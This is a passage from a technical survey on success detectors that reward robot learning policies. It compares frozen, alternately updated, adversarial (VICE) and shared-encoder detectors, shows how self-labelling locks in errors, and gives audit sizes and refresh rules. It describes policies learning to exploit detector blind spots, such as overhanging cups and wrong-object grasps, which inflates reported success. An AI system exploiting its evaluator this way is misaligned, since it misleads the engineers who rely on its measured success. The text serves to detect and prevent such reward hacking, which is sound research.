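If the detector also scores the final attempts, even the improvement is uncertain, as with the overhanging cups. Having people score the attempts removes that uncertainty, but a success rate alone still doesn't show which failures remain, such as the wrong-object failures in the drawer experiments.

Final evaluations also contain too few failures to measure a false-positive rate. Across the five tasks in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the best policies failed 16 times in 600 trials, including twice in 120 trials on phone packaging. The training attempts would be much more useful because they probably include more failures. If the failure rate in the 96-robot run stayed between the rates measured before and after it, the operators labelled between about 160 and 2,000 failures. Running a frozen detector on recordings of the training attempts in chronological order would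 show how its errors changed as the policy improved. The paper does not describe such a test.

Policy success can help compare learned judges when only the judge changes. In simulation, Ghasemipour and colleagues trained policies from equivalent starting checkpoints using two different reward models. One used a network pretrained on images and text together, and the other used a network whose image and text parts had been pretrained separately. The first produced better policies with 20% of the demonstrations than the second did with 80%. Because the starting checkpoints were equivalent, the better reward model very likely explains the difference. The comparison shows which reward model was more useful for training, but it does not give either model's error rates on the policies it helped produce.

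## Should the detector be retrained together with the policy or apart from it?

On current evidence, the best choice is to keep the detector separate from the policy, leave it unchanged while the policy trains, and update it between rounds on audited labels. In two small robot studies, policies did better when trained with an updated reward model than with a fixed one. Neither study reports the reward model's false-positive rate before and after an update, so they are better evidence about policy success than about calibration.

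Engineers could also freeze the detector permanently, retrain it continuously against the policy, or use the same network weights for both.

### Freezing the detector

1. Engineers collect examples of success and failure and train the detector.
2. The robots run the current policy, and the detector labels their rollouts.
3. Engineers retrain the policy on these labels and deploy it.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the same detector.

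*PAKT* did this for four assembly tasks, including pushing a memory module into its slot. For each task, an operator moved the robot by remote control and recorded about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure. The failures included hard negatives, which look almost right, such as a part only halfway in or a memory module touching the wrong slot. An improving policy is likely to produce more such failures, so including them helps prepare the detector for later policies.

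The classifiers then stayed frozen while the policies learned, and the final policies succeeded in 98–100% of trials. If a person judged those trials, the classifiers can't have rewarded many half-inserted parts. But new types of failure, which a frozen detector might misjudge, had few chances to appear, because the robot already held the part at the start, its starting position varied by only 2 cm in each direction, and the operator took over whenever the policy lost its alignment. Hard negatives also cover only the failures that somebody thought of.

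A policy can still learn the errors that remain under this arrangement, as happened with the frozen reward model of Zhang and colleagues and the faulty arithmetic checker of Egashira and colleagues. A robot may learn them more slowly than a language model because it makes far fewer attempts. The arithmetic experiment did not test whether retraining the checker would have helped.

The main advantage of a frozen detector is that it always gives the same recording the same label. If engineers update the detector along with the policy, changes in either can move the reported success rate. Suppose the true success rate for cups rises from 60% to 70%, while an update cuts the detector's false-positive rate from 20% to 5% and leaves its true-positive rate at 90%. The reported rate rises only from 62% to 64.5%. Engineers can mostly restore the comparison by running the new detector on the stored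 round-one rollouts, which lowers the reported rate for that round from 62% to 56%.

A frozen detector doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between rounds either, because its error rates still depend on what the policy does.

### Alternating updates

1. The current policy collects a batch of rollouts.
2. A person, a sensor or another independent source labels the outcomes.
3. Engineers update the detector on these labels and then freeze it.
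4. They rescore the stored rollouts with the new version, so that all the training data follows one standard.
5. They train the policy on those scores, deploy it and return to step 1.

*FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) follows all five steps. Amin and colleagues also retrain their value function every round, though they restart it from a pretrained checkpoint each time.

A model that predicts success partway through a rollout has an extra reason to need updating. Wu and colleagues define the ideal output of their reward model, eVTA0, at time *t* as

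$$r_t = P_\pi(S=1 \mid o_0,\dots,o_t)$$

where *S* = 1 means that the rollout ends in success, the *o* terms are the observations so far, and *π* is the policy that will carry on from there. Suppose the gripper is holding the cup above the coaster. If the old policy finishes the job from there 60% of the time and the new policy 90%, the correct prediction for the same image changes from 0.6 to 0.9. A frozen predictor would become miscalibrated even if it never misjudged a finished rollout. A verdict on the finished rollout doesn't have this problem, because the cup is either on the coaster or not, whichever policy put it there.

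Tan and colleagues likewise define the risk of failure relative to the policy. After each policy change, they treat the model's risk scores as provisional until they have updated the model with new rollouts.

### What RLER compared

Wu and colleagues built RLER (RL with Evolving Rewards) around eVTA0, alternating between updating eVTA0 and training the policy. They tested it on a real robot arm with two tasks: moving a carrot from a running conveyor to a plate, and placing one shuttlecock on top of another. In the first round, they trained eVTA0 on 50 rollouts from the starting policy, then used its rewards to improve the policy. In the second round, they collected 50 rollouts from the improved policy, updated eVTA0 on them, and trained the policy again.

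The comparison policy learned from a fixed but up-to-date eVTA0, which Wu and colleagues had trained once on all 100 rollouts, including the 50 from the round-one policy. The table shows how many test trials succeeded. The unfamiliar conditions changed the objects' position, rotation or appearance.

| Policy | Carrot, familiar | Carrot, unfamiliar | Shuttlecock, familiar | Shuttlecock, unfamiliar |
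|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 24 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 21 of 30 | 9 of 20 |
| RLER, round 1 | 25 of 25 | 10 of 25 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 20 |
| RLER, round 2 | 25 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 27 of 30 | 16 of 20 |
| Fixed reward model | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 | 26 of 30 | 13 of 20 |

Overall, RLER outperformed the fixed reward model by 12 percentage points on carrots and 8 on shuttlecocks. In the unfamiliar conditions, it led by 20 points on carrots and 15 on shuttlecocks.

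These leads amount to a few trials. RLER moved six more carrots than the fixed version, and four of those came from five trials in which the carrot lay farther away. Across both tasks, RLER succeeded in 85 of 100 trials and the fixed version in 75, a gap of 10 points with a 95% interval from about −1 to 21. The interval doesn't account for variation between training runs, which could be large.

Both reward models learned from the same rollouts, so the experiment can't show how badly an old detector would judge a new policy. It compares training the reward model in two stages with training it in one. The policy was also trained in two stages under RLER but only one in the comparison, and that difference may explain some or all of the gain.

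Wu and colleagues do not say who or what labelled the 100 real rollouts, but their method takes outcome labels as given, so eVTA0 does not learn from its own predictions. Because some attempts fail only when time runs out, they give each failed rollout a target between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the rollout resembles a successful one. This may make a better reward, but it would hurt calibration on failures that resemble successes, where a fleet needs it most. An overhanging cup looks a lot like a successful placement, so its target could be well above zero even though every such rollout is a failure.

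### A closer test of refreshing

Tan and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of updates. Their evaluator estimates both progress and the risk of eventual failure, because the two can conflict. For example, pushing a misaligned connector towards its socket can look like progress while making a jam more likely. The policy's reward combines these estimates with the final outcome from an independent check.

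Each training method got 300 rollouts per task on two real tasks, inserting a peg and stacking cups. The full method averaged 92% success, compared with 83% for a policy trained with Robometer. This comparison can't settle whether the detector should be retrained together with the policy, because the two evaluators differ in several ways. Robometer wasn't updated on new rollouts, but it also has a different architecture and no penalty for predicted failure.

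The more useful comparison keeps the same evaluator in both versions.

| Version | Peg insertion | Cup stacking |
|---|---|---|
| Initial fitting to the task, then regular updates | 91% | 93% |
| Initial fitting to the task, then frozen | 83% | 89% |
| No initial fitting, but regular updates | 77% | 85% |

Updating the detector added 8 points on one task and 4 on the other. Fitting it to the task before policy training began added more, 14 and 8 points. A team that can do only one of these should probably start with a detector fitted to its own robots and tasks.

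Each result comes from a single training run, and Tan and colleagues don't fully document how many test attempts each percentage is based on. Even with 100 attempts per version, chance could explain a gap of 8 points. They also say they have not shown that the evaluator stays calibrated after a policy update. The independent check supplied the final outcomes in every version, so the frozen evaluator could not mislabel a failure as a success. A fleet that relies on its detector for that label could lose more by freezing the detector. It could also lose less, because a verdict on a finished rollout goes out of date more slowly than a prediction.

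### Updating the simulator but not the judge

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used both approaches in *VLAW*. They improved a VLA over two rounds by training it partly on imagined rollouts from a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen if the robot took a given action. A fine-tuned vision-language model served as the success detector, picking out the imagined successes for the policy to imitate. They trained the world model on new real rollouts in each round, but they trained the detector only on the first round's real rollouts, which were labeled for success whenever the robot was reset, so the detector was frozen in the second round.

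Success across five real tasks still rose in both rounds, from 46.0% to 74.4% and then to 86.8%. A policy that imitated only the real successes reached 75.2%. One extra round did not noticeably hurt the frozen reward model, but the policy also trained on real successes with reliable labels, which would have limited any damage.

Guo and colleagues first asked the reward model for a plain yes or no on 40 rollouts they had labelled by hand, and it accepted 8 of the 18 failures. They switched to accepting a rollout only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which greatly reduced the false positives.

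An imagined rollout can also mislead a perfect judge if the video shows success where the real robot would have failed. Guo and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded actions in the world model. A version trained only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of 20 real failures as successes. A version also trained on the policy's own rollouts made that mistake once, though correct predictions of success fell slightly, from 28 to 26 out of 30. The test evaluated a video generator rather than a success detector, but it clearly shows how much a model can gain from a policy's real failures.

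Alternating updates have their own risks. A detector updated only on recent failures could forget older ones and start scoring dropped cups as successes again, just when the policy is no longer being trained to avoid dropping them. Guo and colleagues guard against a similar problem in the world model by mixing in its original training data. New failures also become scarce. If the second batch of carrot rollouts in RLER went as well as the round-one tests, it contained only about 15 failures for eVTA0 to learn from.

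### Training the detector against the policy

VICE, short for variational inverse control with events, updates the detector continuously and needs no labelled failures.

1. A person records images of the finished task.
2. The policy practises, and all the images from its attempts count as failures, even those that show a success.
3. A classifier trains to tell the two sets of images apart.
4. The policy trains to raise the classifier's score, and the cycle returns to step 2.

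Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in their paper on *SERL*, a software package for robot learning, explain that the odd second step is meant to stop the policy from exploiting the classifier's mistakes. If a policy starts producing overhanging cups, they soon fill the failure set, and the classifier scores them lower. This counters the amplification described earlier without anyone having to notice the problem.

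*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) compared its method, VICE, which retrains the classifier together with the policy, with a classifier trained once on successes and on states from a random policy. Both methods solved a simulated maze, but only VICE succeeded on a walking task and a pushing task. However, the fixed classifier had few hard negatives, because a random policy rarely comes close to success. A fixed classifier prepared as carefully as the one in *PAKT* might have done better.

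The price is that the classifier's output stops being a probability of success. Let *p*<sub>goal</sub>(*x*) be the frequency of image *x* among the goal images and *p*<sub>policy</sub>(*x*) its frequency among the policy's images. If the classifier trains on equal numbers of each, its best output *D* for that image maximises

$$p_{\text{goal}}\log D + p_{\text{policy}}\log(1-D)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives *p*<sub>goal</sub>/*D* = *p*<sub>policy</sub>/(1 − *D*), and therefore

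$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{goal}}(x)}{p_{\text{goal}}(x)+p_{\text{policy}}(x)}$$

To keep things simple, suppose the classifier uses only the last image of each rollout, the policy's successes look just like the goal images, and its failures never do. With a base rate of *p*, a success image then appears among the policy's images *p* times as often as among the goal images, so

$$D^* = \frac{1}{1+p}$$

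A well-placed cup scores 0.91 when the policy succeeds 10% of the time, 0.63 at 60% and 0.53 at 90%. At 100% it scores 0.5, and the classifier can no longer distinguish the policy's images from the goal images. The cup is on the coaster in every case, so a calibrated detector would always score it 1. With the threshold of 0.85 from PAKT, this classifier would reject every success once the policy's success rate passed 18%, and the reported success rate would fall to zero.

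With an independent estimate of *p*, engineers could convert the output back to a probability:

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = p\,\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}$$

For a success image, the fraction is 1/*p* and the result is correctly 1. But the conversion works only if the policy's successes resemble the goal images. If a new strategy, such as the right-handed grasp in the bowl experiment, also made the final images look different, VICE would score those successes near zero, and the conversion would not correct those scores.

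VICE can still work as a reward, because the policy only needs a higher score for success than for failure. In this simplified case failures always score 0, so the gap only narrows from nearly 1 towards 0.5 as the policy improves. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, used VICE to train a three-fingered robot hand to slide beads along a rod. After about 20 hours, the policy succeeded in more than 80% of test attempts, compared with 10% for random actions. They judged success by the beads' final positions, not by the classifier.

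Zhu and colleagues also drew the failure images from the whole history of practice, which contains many early failures. This slows the slide towards 0.5, because *p* is then the average success rate over all past policies. It also makes the score for a well-placed object depend on how long the robot has been practising, so the score can't be used to compare rounds. A fleet that trains with VICE would need a separate detector to report its success rate.

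### Using one network for both

A VLA already contains an image encoder, which turns each camera image into a list of numbers called features. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these features to judge success as well.

1. Engineers run the final images of successful demonstrations through the policy's encoder and store the features as references.
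2. After each attempt, they run its final image through the same encoder.
3. They measure the average squared distance *d* from the new features to the nearest references and convert it to a score, *s* = exp(−*d*/*τ*), where *τ* is a constant chosen for the task.
4. A score above a threshold counts as a success and supplies the reward for training the policy.

This requires no second large model and no labelled failures, and the demonstrations serve two purposes. It is still only a proposal, and Schaffer and colleagues report no results for the reward. Their targets are a false-positive rate of at most 2% and a true-positive rate of at least 90%. The robot put a cube in a container in 28 of 50 attempts, but it learned to do so by imitation alone.

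The detector could start accepting failed placements if retraining the policy changed the encoder. Suppose a well-placed cup lies at a distance of 0.1 from the references and an overhanging cup at 0.3. With *τ* = 0.2, they score 0.61 and 0.22, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder to help choose actions, and the difference between the two cups may hardly affect that choice once the gripper has let go. If all the distances shrink to a third, the scores become 0.85 and 0.61, and the detector accepts both cups.

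Unlike the other kinds of drift, this one can occur even if the robots' behaviour does not change. In the earlier formula for the false-positive rate, a frozen detector accepts each type of failure at a fixed rate, and only the mix of failures shifts. With shared weights, the acceptance rates can change too. Recomputing the reference features with the new encoder would not be enough, because the threshold and *τ* would still be set for the old one. Keeping the old reference features would be worse, because they might not be comparable with the new encoder's features.

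Schaffer and colleagues avoid the problem by freezing the encoder. In their first planned experiment, they also leave the VLA unchanged and train a small added controller to correct its movements. They leave retraining the whole policy for later, when a fixed copy of the encoder would be used to compute the reward. Using a fixed copy would be safer, but it gives up much of the benefit of sharing, because the robot has to run two encoders once the policy's own encoder has changed. The detector is then effectively a separate, frozen model built from an earlier version of the policy.

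Shared features also make the detector more likely to miss the policy's mistakes, and freezing does not fix this. If the encoder barely distinguishes the red cup from the blue one, the policy is more likely to pick up the wrong cup and the detector is more likely to accept it. A separate detector will have blind spots too, but they are less likely to be the same as the policy's.

### When the detector supplies its own labels

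Updating a detector helps only if the new labels correct some of the old detector's errors, as audited labels can. Retraining the detector on its own verdicts is cheaper, but the result can be worse than leaving the detector unchanged.

The detector gives one of the overhanging cups from the first round a score of 0.7 and labels it a success. The rollout then enters the policy's training set as behavior to imitate and the detector's training set as an example of success.

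That round had ten overhanging cups, and the detector accepted eight. If the detector can recognise from its images that a cup is overhanging but can't tell one such cup from another, retraining it on its own verdicts will teach it that 80% of them are successes. It will then score all ten at 0.8 and, with a threshold of 0.5, accept them all, including the two it used to reject.

Retraining the detector on its own verdicts also corrects its random mistakes on good cups. It had accepted 54 of 60, so it learns a score of 0.9 for all of them and stops rejecting any. Retraining therefore averages out random errors but preserves systematic ones. An engineer who checked only the true successes would see the detector's accuracy rise from 90% to 100%.

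Meanwhile, the policy has imitated the 62 accepted rollouts. If it copies them perfectly, the second round of 100 rollouts has 87 good cups and 13 overhanging ones. The detector accepts all 100, so its reported success rate and its false-positive rate are both 100%. The next policy therefore learns from the same mix of good and overhanging cups, and the true success rate stays at 87% in every later round. If the original detector had been kept frozen, it would still have rejected two or three of the 13.

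When the detector is retrained on audited labels, all ten overhanging cups from the first round count as failures. If the images show the overhang clearly enough, the new detector rejects the 13 overhanging cups in the second round, and the next policy imitates only good placements.

Ordinary validation would not reveal the self-labelled detector's errors if the test labels came from the same source as its training labels. In the second round, its verdicts would match the test labels on all 100 rollouts.

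## How can drift be noticed while the fleet is running?

The only dependable way to notice drift is to label some of the newest policy's rollouts independently and compare those labels with the detector's. Signals that take less work to collect can prompt engineers to look sooner, but a detector can get much worse without triggering any of them.

### Why the usual signs fail

A frozen detector's accuracy on an old test set stays the same even if it judges the new policy badly. When Guan and colleagues first tested their judge on the tray task, every hovering cube in the test images was above the rim. The judge accepted none of the failures, so the researchers classed this combination of judge, task and camera as having no blind spot. When the same judge was later used to select training data for a policy, hovering cubes accounted for 81% of the failures it accepted.

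A detector with a good test score may also be accurate for one policy but not for another. Zhou and colleagues used only success classifiers with a test accuracy above 95%, then compared AutoEval's success counts with people's for six policies. On cloth folding, both counted 8 successes in 50 attempts by one policy, but for another policy AutoEval counted 12 and people counted 3. If both judged the same attempts, as the identical counts on many other tasks suggest, the detector accepted at least 9 of 47 failures (19%). After two months of use, the classifiers were still 96% accurate, but that check reused two of the original policies and left out cloth folding. It is good evidence that the detector stays accurate despite wear and small changes in the scene, but not that it stays accurate as the policy changes.

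The detector's own confidence is no better a guide. *CriticHack* reports that on videos of the initial policy opening real drawers, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.34 and wrong-object failures an average of 0.59. There were only ten wrong-object failures, but engineers who reviewed only the low-confidence rollouts would probably have missed most of them.

The reported success rate depends on the policy's performance and on the detector's false positive and false negative rates, so a change in it doesn't show which of the three has changed. *RoboCat* (2023) used success detectors that were about 90% accurate, but relied on people to judge the final results. If those detectors had mislabeled 10% of successes and 10% of failures, a true success rate of 10% would have appeared as 18%, and a true rate of 90% as 82%.

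### How easy failures hide the costly ones

AUROC can look healthy for a different reason, even on fresh rollouts. It is an average over all pairs of one success and one failure, and most of those pairs may involve failures that are easy to recognise. If a share *q* of the failures involve the wrong object, then

$$A_{\text{all}} = q\,A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{other}}$$

where the three terms are the AUROCs of successes against all failures, wrong-object failures and other failures. The identity is exact, because every pair contains one kind of failure or the other.

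*CriticHack* applied it to 512 attempts by the initial drawer policy, which included 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 against the other failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures, which is close to guessing. With *q* = 72/424 = 0.17, the combined figure is

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850$$

The combined AUROC would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success. Something close to this happened on the second drawer layout, where the combined AUROC was 0.813 over nearly 21,000 attempts by initial and trained policies. The AUROC for wrong-object failures was 0.372, which is worse than guessing.

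A large change in the mix of failures may barely change the overall AUROC. Wrong-object failures rose from about a sixth of all failures to about a third after training on Robometer's scores. If both component AUROCs had stayed the same, the overall AUROC would have fallen only from 0.85 to 0.79.

### Signals that need no new labels

The easiest signal to monitor is a change in the distribution of the detector's scores, since the fleet already records them. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026) tested a related alarm on failure monitors, which use a VLA's internal features during an attempt to predict whether the attempt will fail. They replayed recorded runs of four VLAs in which both the task and the policy version changed without warning. The average AUROC of a frozen monitor fell from 0.62 to 0.536.

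The statistical test for a shift did not reliably catch such changes. In one set of simulations, it flagged the shift a median of 17 episodes late. On the real recordings, it flagged a shift for only one of the four VLAs. The test needed 30 runs as a reference, but only 15 came before the switch, so the reference included runs from after the switch.

A fleet with hundreds of rollouts per round would have enough reference data, and its engineers know when they deploy a new policy. But a change in scores after deployment isn't enough to show drift, because a better policy should also change the scores. On the second drawer layout in *CriticHack*, Robometer's mean score rose by 0.061 when policies trained on its scores and by 0.056 when they trained on the simulator's measurements. Wrong-object failures increased only in the first case, so the mean score could not have distinguished the two.

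Running two detectors on the same rollouts takes a little more work. Engineers can compare an old version with a new one, or with a different model, and review the cases where they disagree. This comparison misses errors that both detectors make. On the drawers, Robometer and RoboReward both scored wrong-object failures about as high as successes, so comparing them would have revealed little. Agreement is also weak evidence that the detectors are right on assembly tasks, where Navasardyan and colleagues found even the best detectors were not far above chance.

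A second camera can provide evidence that the first may miss. Guan and colleagues had a judge recheck each rollout it accepted, this time from another angle, and kept the rollout for training only if it passed again. In the setting where this helped most, the judge's low front camera made it hard to tell whether a cube was in the tray or behind it. Adding the second view there raised the trained policy's success rate from 75.6% to 94.0%. A fleet could also record how often the judge's verdicts differ between the two views and treat an increase as a warning.

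A separate sensor, such as the pressure pad under the coaster, is more independent still, but it also makes mistakes. The scripted rule for folded socks in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* was wrong about 20% of the time in each direction. Suppose a detector has false-positive and false-negative rates of 5%, and its mistakes are independent of the rule's. The rule and the detector will disagree on 23% of rollouts. If the detector's false-positive rate then triples to 15% while the policy succeeds 90% of the time, disagreement rises only to 23.6%, which would be very hard to notice. A sensor this noisy is therefore of little use for detecting a rise in false positives when the policy usually succeeds.

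### How many rollouts to audit

Auditing a random sample of the newest policy's rollouts avoids these problems. A person labels each rollout without seeing the detector's output and records the type of each failure.

Suppose engineers know from earlier work that the detector's false-positive rate was 5%, and they want an alarm if it reaches 15%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching the increase. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842, so the number of true failures they need is

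$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}+0.842\sqrt{0.15\times0.85}}{0.15-0.05}\right)^2 \approx 44$$

A workable rule would be to raise the alarm if the detector accepted five or more of the 44. This rule gives a false alarm about 7% of the time and catches an acceptance rate of 15% about 81% of the time.

Successful rollouts do not count towards the 44, so the audit requires more rollouts as the policy improves. The last column of the table shows how much auditing is needed to test one kind of failure separately if it makes up 17% of all failures, as wrong-object failures did for the initial drawer policy.

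| True success rate | Rollouts to find 44 failures | Rollouts to find 44 of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88 | about 520 |
| 90% | 440 | about 2,600 |
| 97% | about 1,470 | about 8,600 |

These are averages, so a given sample may contain fewer failures. The calculation also treats the old rate of 5% as known. If that rate were estimated from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit would need about 110 failures.

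The labelling may still be practical. Zhou and colleagues estimate that a person can go through 50 AutoEval trials in one or two minutes, so 440 would take 9 to 18 minutes. But the outcomes of their tasks are easy to see, and checking whether a connector is fully seated would take longer.

Splitting the failures by kind reveals weak spots that both an overall rate and AUROC hide. Even a named kind can be too broad. In the tray runs trained on true successes, the judge accepted 82 of 91 hovers below the rim but only 4 of 84 at or above it. Counting all the hovers together would have given an acceptance rate of 49%, which is far from the rate for either group. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting the policy's success rate, the frequency of each kind of failure, the number of accepted failures per attempt, and the share of those failures that the detector accepts.

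When failures are scarce, engineers can also stage them. Guan and colleagues confirmed the blind spot below the rim by holding a cup at several heights above the coaster. Staging provides enough examples of a known failure without thousands of rollouts, but it can't reveal failures nobody has thought of or show how often the policy produces the staged one.

Auditing a sample of both approved and rejected rollouts lets engineers estimate the detector's false-positive and true-positive rates, provided they weight each group by its share of all rollouts. Some teams may prefer to audit only approved rollouts, because only those enter training. This measures precision directly, and is the right test if the only concern is how many failures the policy will imitate. However, it does not reveal missed successes, and it is a poor test for drift because precision can change little even when the false-positive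 rate rises sharply. For example, if the policy succeeds 90% of the time and the true-positive rate is 95%, a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 15% lowers precision only from 99.4% to 98.3%.

### A check before training

An audit uses labels to measure how a detector handles the current policy's failures. *CriticHack* uses the same kind of labels to predict which failures will become more common if the policy trains on the detector's scores.

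1. Run the current policy once on a fixed set of starting conditions.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. A simulator can do this automatically, or a person can watch the videos.
3. Score every rollout with the detector.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the rollouts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to produce more of them.

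The competing rollouts are every rollout on the drawer task, but only the successful stacks of the target on the stacking task. The next table lists the scores from seven studies.

| Task and reward | Mean for wrong-object failures | Mean for competing rollouts | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Increase |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Increase |
| Drawer, Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Increase |
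| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Increase |
| Drawer, re-rendered reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No increase |
| Stacking with the decoy in second position, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase |
| The same stacking layout, re-rendered reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No increase |

Two more stacking studies, with different arrangements of the cubes, also led to a prediction of no increase. The predictions held in all nine studies, judged against training on the simulator's own signal. Seven came before training, all except those for the two drawer layouts with plain Robometer scores.

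The check used 120 to 512 rollouts, while a single training run used 5,040. It also did better than AUROC in a separate set of five small drawer runs. The gap between the wrong-object mean and the overall mean had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured change in wrong-object failures, compared with 0.10 for the AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures.

All nine studies come from one group, use two simulated tasks and concern one kind of failure. On the real drawer videos, wrong-object failures scored 0.59, compared with an overall mean of 0.10, so the check predicts that these failures would increase there too. Nobody has trained a policy on those real images to test that prediction. The check also can't assess a failure that the current policy never produces.

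Both means in step 4 depend on what the policy does, and a new policy can introduce new failures or remove low-scoring ones that lowered the overall mean. A fleet should therefore probably repeat the check for each new policy. This is an inference, since *CriticHack* did not test the check over successive fleet rounds. A fleet that filters rollouts instead of training on scores could compare acceptance rates rather than mean scores.

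A later check may stop predicting an increase in a failure even though the problem remains. In the constant-score version of the drawer example, this happens once wrong-object failures make up 37% of attempts. Engineers therefore need to measure how common each failure is as well as estimate whether it is likely to rise or fall. They can do both with the same labelled rollouts.

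## How often should a detector be refreshed, and with which labels?

No published study appears to have compared refresh intervals for a robot success detector, so the schedules described here come from existing practice or from inferences about how drift works. A reasonable default is to audit the detector whenever the policy changes, before the next policy trains on the detector's labels, and to refresh it if it accepts too many failures.

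### Comparisons from other fields

The closest comparison comes from language models. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trained a small model to summarise text and varied the number of policy updates between retrainings of the reward model. Longer intervals gave better final results, possibly because the value function is inaccurate for a while after each change of reward model, so a short interval leaves little time for useful training. Shorter intervals may still be better when engineers can run only a few updates.

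*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), however, reports that periodic updates to language models help more as the period gets shorter, but also take more computing. *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (2026) regenerated the reference images used in an image generator's reward every 5, 10 or 20 training steps, and every 10 worked best. None of this gives a refresh interval that a robot fleet can copy. But a refresh can take more work than the labelling, because any network that learned from the old scores has to adjust to the new ones.

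Robot studies have compared refreshing a detector with leaving it unchanged. Tan and colleagues measured policy success, which was slightly higher with regular updates. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, evaluated the detector itself. An operator confirmed successes while the robot trained, and the success classifier learned from those confirmations. All other frames counted as provisional failures, even those the classifier had classified as successes, so its false positives could not become success labels.

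While a robot practised pushing candy, the researchers changed the scene twice. The updated classifier's balanced accuracy against the operator's labels dropped after each change, recovered, and ended at about 96%. A classifier left unchanged fell to about 46%, no better than guessing. The test frames came from the same pool as the training frames, which probably inflates the updated classifier's score. The drop also came mainly from the changed scene rather than from a changed policy.

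### Three rules for when to refresh

The simplest rule is to refresh the detector every round, as both RLER and Qi and colleagues do. This suits drift caused by the policy, because the policy changes every round. But it uses labels even when the detector hasn't drifted.

Engineers can also refresh the detector after a set amount of new data, which is the natural choice when the policy learns continuously. They should count failures rather than rollouts, because failures become scarcer as the policy improves. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a version of this rule for checking logistics records, where people review every case. Five similar errors trigger an update, which the system then tests on past cases.

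Under the third rule, a refresh starts when an audit crosses a limit. This avoids unnecessary retraining, but audits are noisy. The earlier rule, which raises an alarm at five or more accepted failures out of 44, has a false-alarm rate of 7%, so the chance of at least one false alarm over ten rounds is about 52%. An alarm should therefore lead to a closer look and a candidate update, not an automatic replacement.

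A detector's AUROC also depends on which label it is measured against. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied language models that proposed ways to process heart recordings on a small device. One checker tested only whether a proposal fitted the device's time and memory limits. As the models learned to respect those limits, a larger share of the remaining failures fitted the device but failed for other reasons. The checker's AUROC against overall success therefore fell, even though it still identified perfectly which proposals met the limits.

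Refreshing whenever that AUROC fell by 0.05 would have triggered an update in all four test settings. The updates, trained on overall-success labels, lowered the checker's average AUROC on its own task from 1.00 to 0.72. A robot detector that checks only whether a cup is on the coaster could degrade in the same way once most failures involve the wrong cup. The limit should apply to the failures the detector is supposed to catch, with each kind counted separately.

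### Why a policy jump matters more than time

In the earlier formula for the false-positive rate, retraining changes each failure type's share, *w<sub>k</sub>*(*m*). If a frozen detector's acceptance rates, *a*(*m*), stay the same, the change between rounds *j* and *k* has an upper limit:

$$|\text{FPR}_k-\text{FPR}_j| \le \left(a_{\max}-a_{\min}\right)\times\tfrac12\sum_m |w_k(m)-w_j(m)|$$

The sum measures how far the mix of failures has moved, and time does not appear in the formula. In the first cup example, gross failures fell from 75% of all failures to 25% and overhanging cups rose from 25% to 75%, so half the sum is 0.5. The acceptance rates ranged from 0 to 0.8, so the limit is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which equals the rise from 20% to 60%.

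Two measurements are consistent with this, although they involve very different detectors. AutoEval's classifiers stayed accurate for two months on policies they had evaluated before, while the failure programs of Qi and colleagues lost much of their accuracy after a single retraining.

The success rate is a poor guide to how far the policy has moved, so better reasons to audit early are a new base model, a new training method, a large batch of new data, or a strategy nobody has seen before. Parts also wear, cameras move and light changes over time, so even a fleet that rarely updates its policy needs an occasional audit.

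### How deep the refresh should go

A refresh can move the threshold, recalibrate the scores or retrain the model. The right depth depends on what has changed.

| What has changed | Example with cups | Refresh that can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the base rate | Every kind of failure is rarer in the same proportion | Recalibrate the scores for the new base rate |
| All scores have shifted, but successes still outrank failures | Dimmer light lowers every score | Move the threshold, and recalibrate if anything uses the probabilities |
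| A failure scores as high as a success | An overhanging cup looks well placed | Retrain with examples of that failure |
| A new kind of success scores as low as a failure | A pushed cup looks wrong | Retrain with examples of that success |
| The images do not show the difference | The gripper hides the gap under the cup | Add a camera or sensor |

In the drawer task in *CriticHack*, wrong-object failures scored almost as high as successes. A new threshold or ordinary recalibration would not fix this, because neither changes the order of the scores.

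Setting a separate threshold for each task can help a little more. Robometer accepted far more failed attempts at folding a towel than at moving a banana, so a stricter threshold for towel folding alone might help. It would not help if failed folds scored as high as successful ones.

### Thresholds that follow the policy

Two robot systems reset their thresholds as the policy improves. Both use failure monitors, which call in a person during an attempt, so their results apply only indirectly to detectors that label finished rollouts.

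*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) monitors a policy by comparing its internal features during an attempt with those from human demonstrations. It raises an alarm when the distance to the closest demonstration passes a threshold. In each of three stages, it uses 30 robot attempts to set the threshold, then keeps it fixed for 30 more, which test the monitor and supply training data for the next policy. Resetting the threshold each time makes sense because retraining can change the policy's features.

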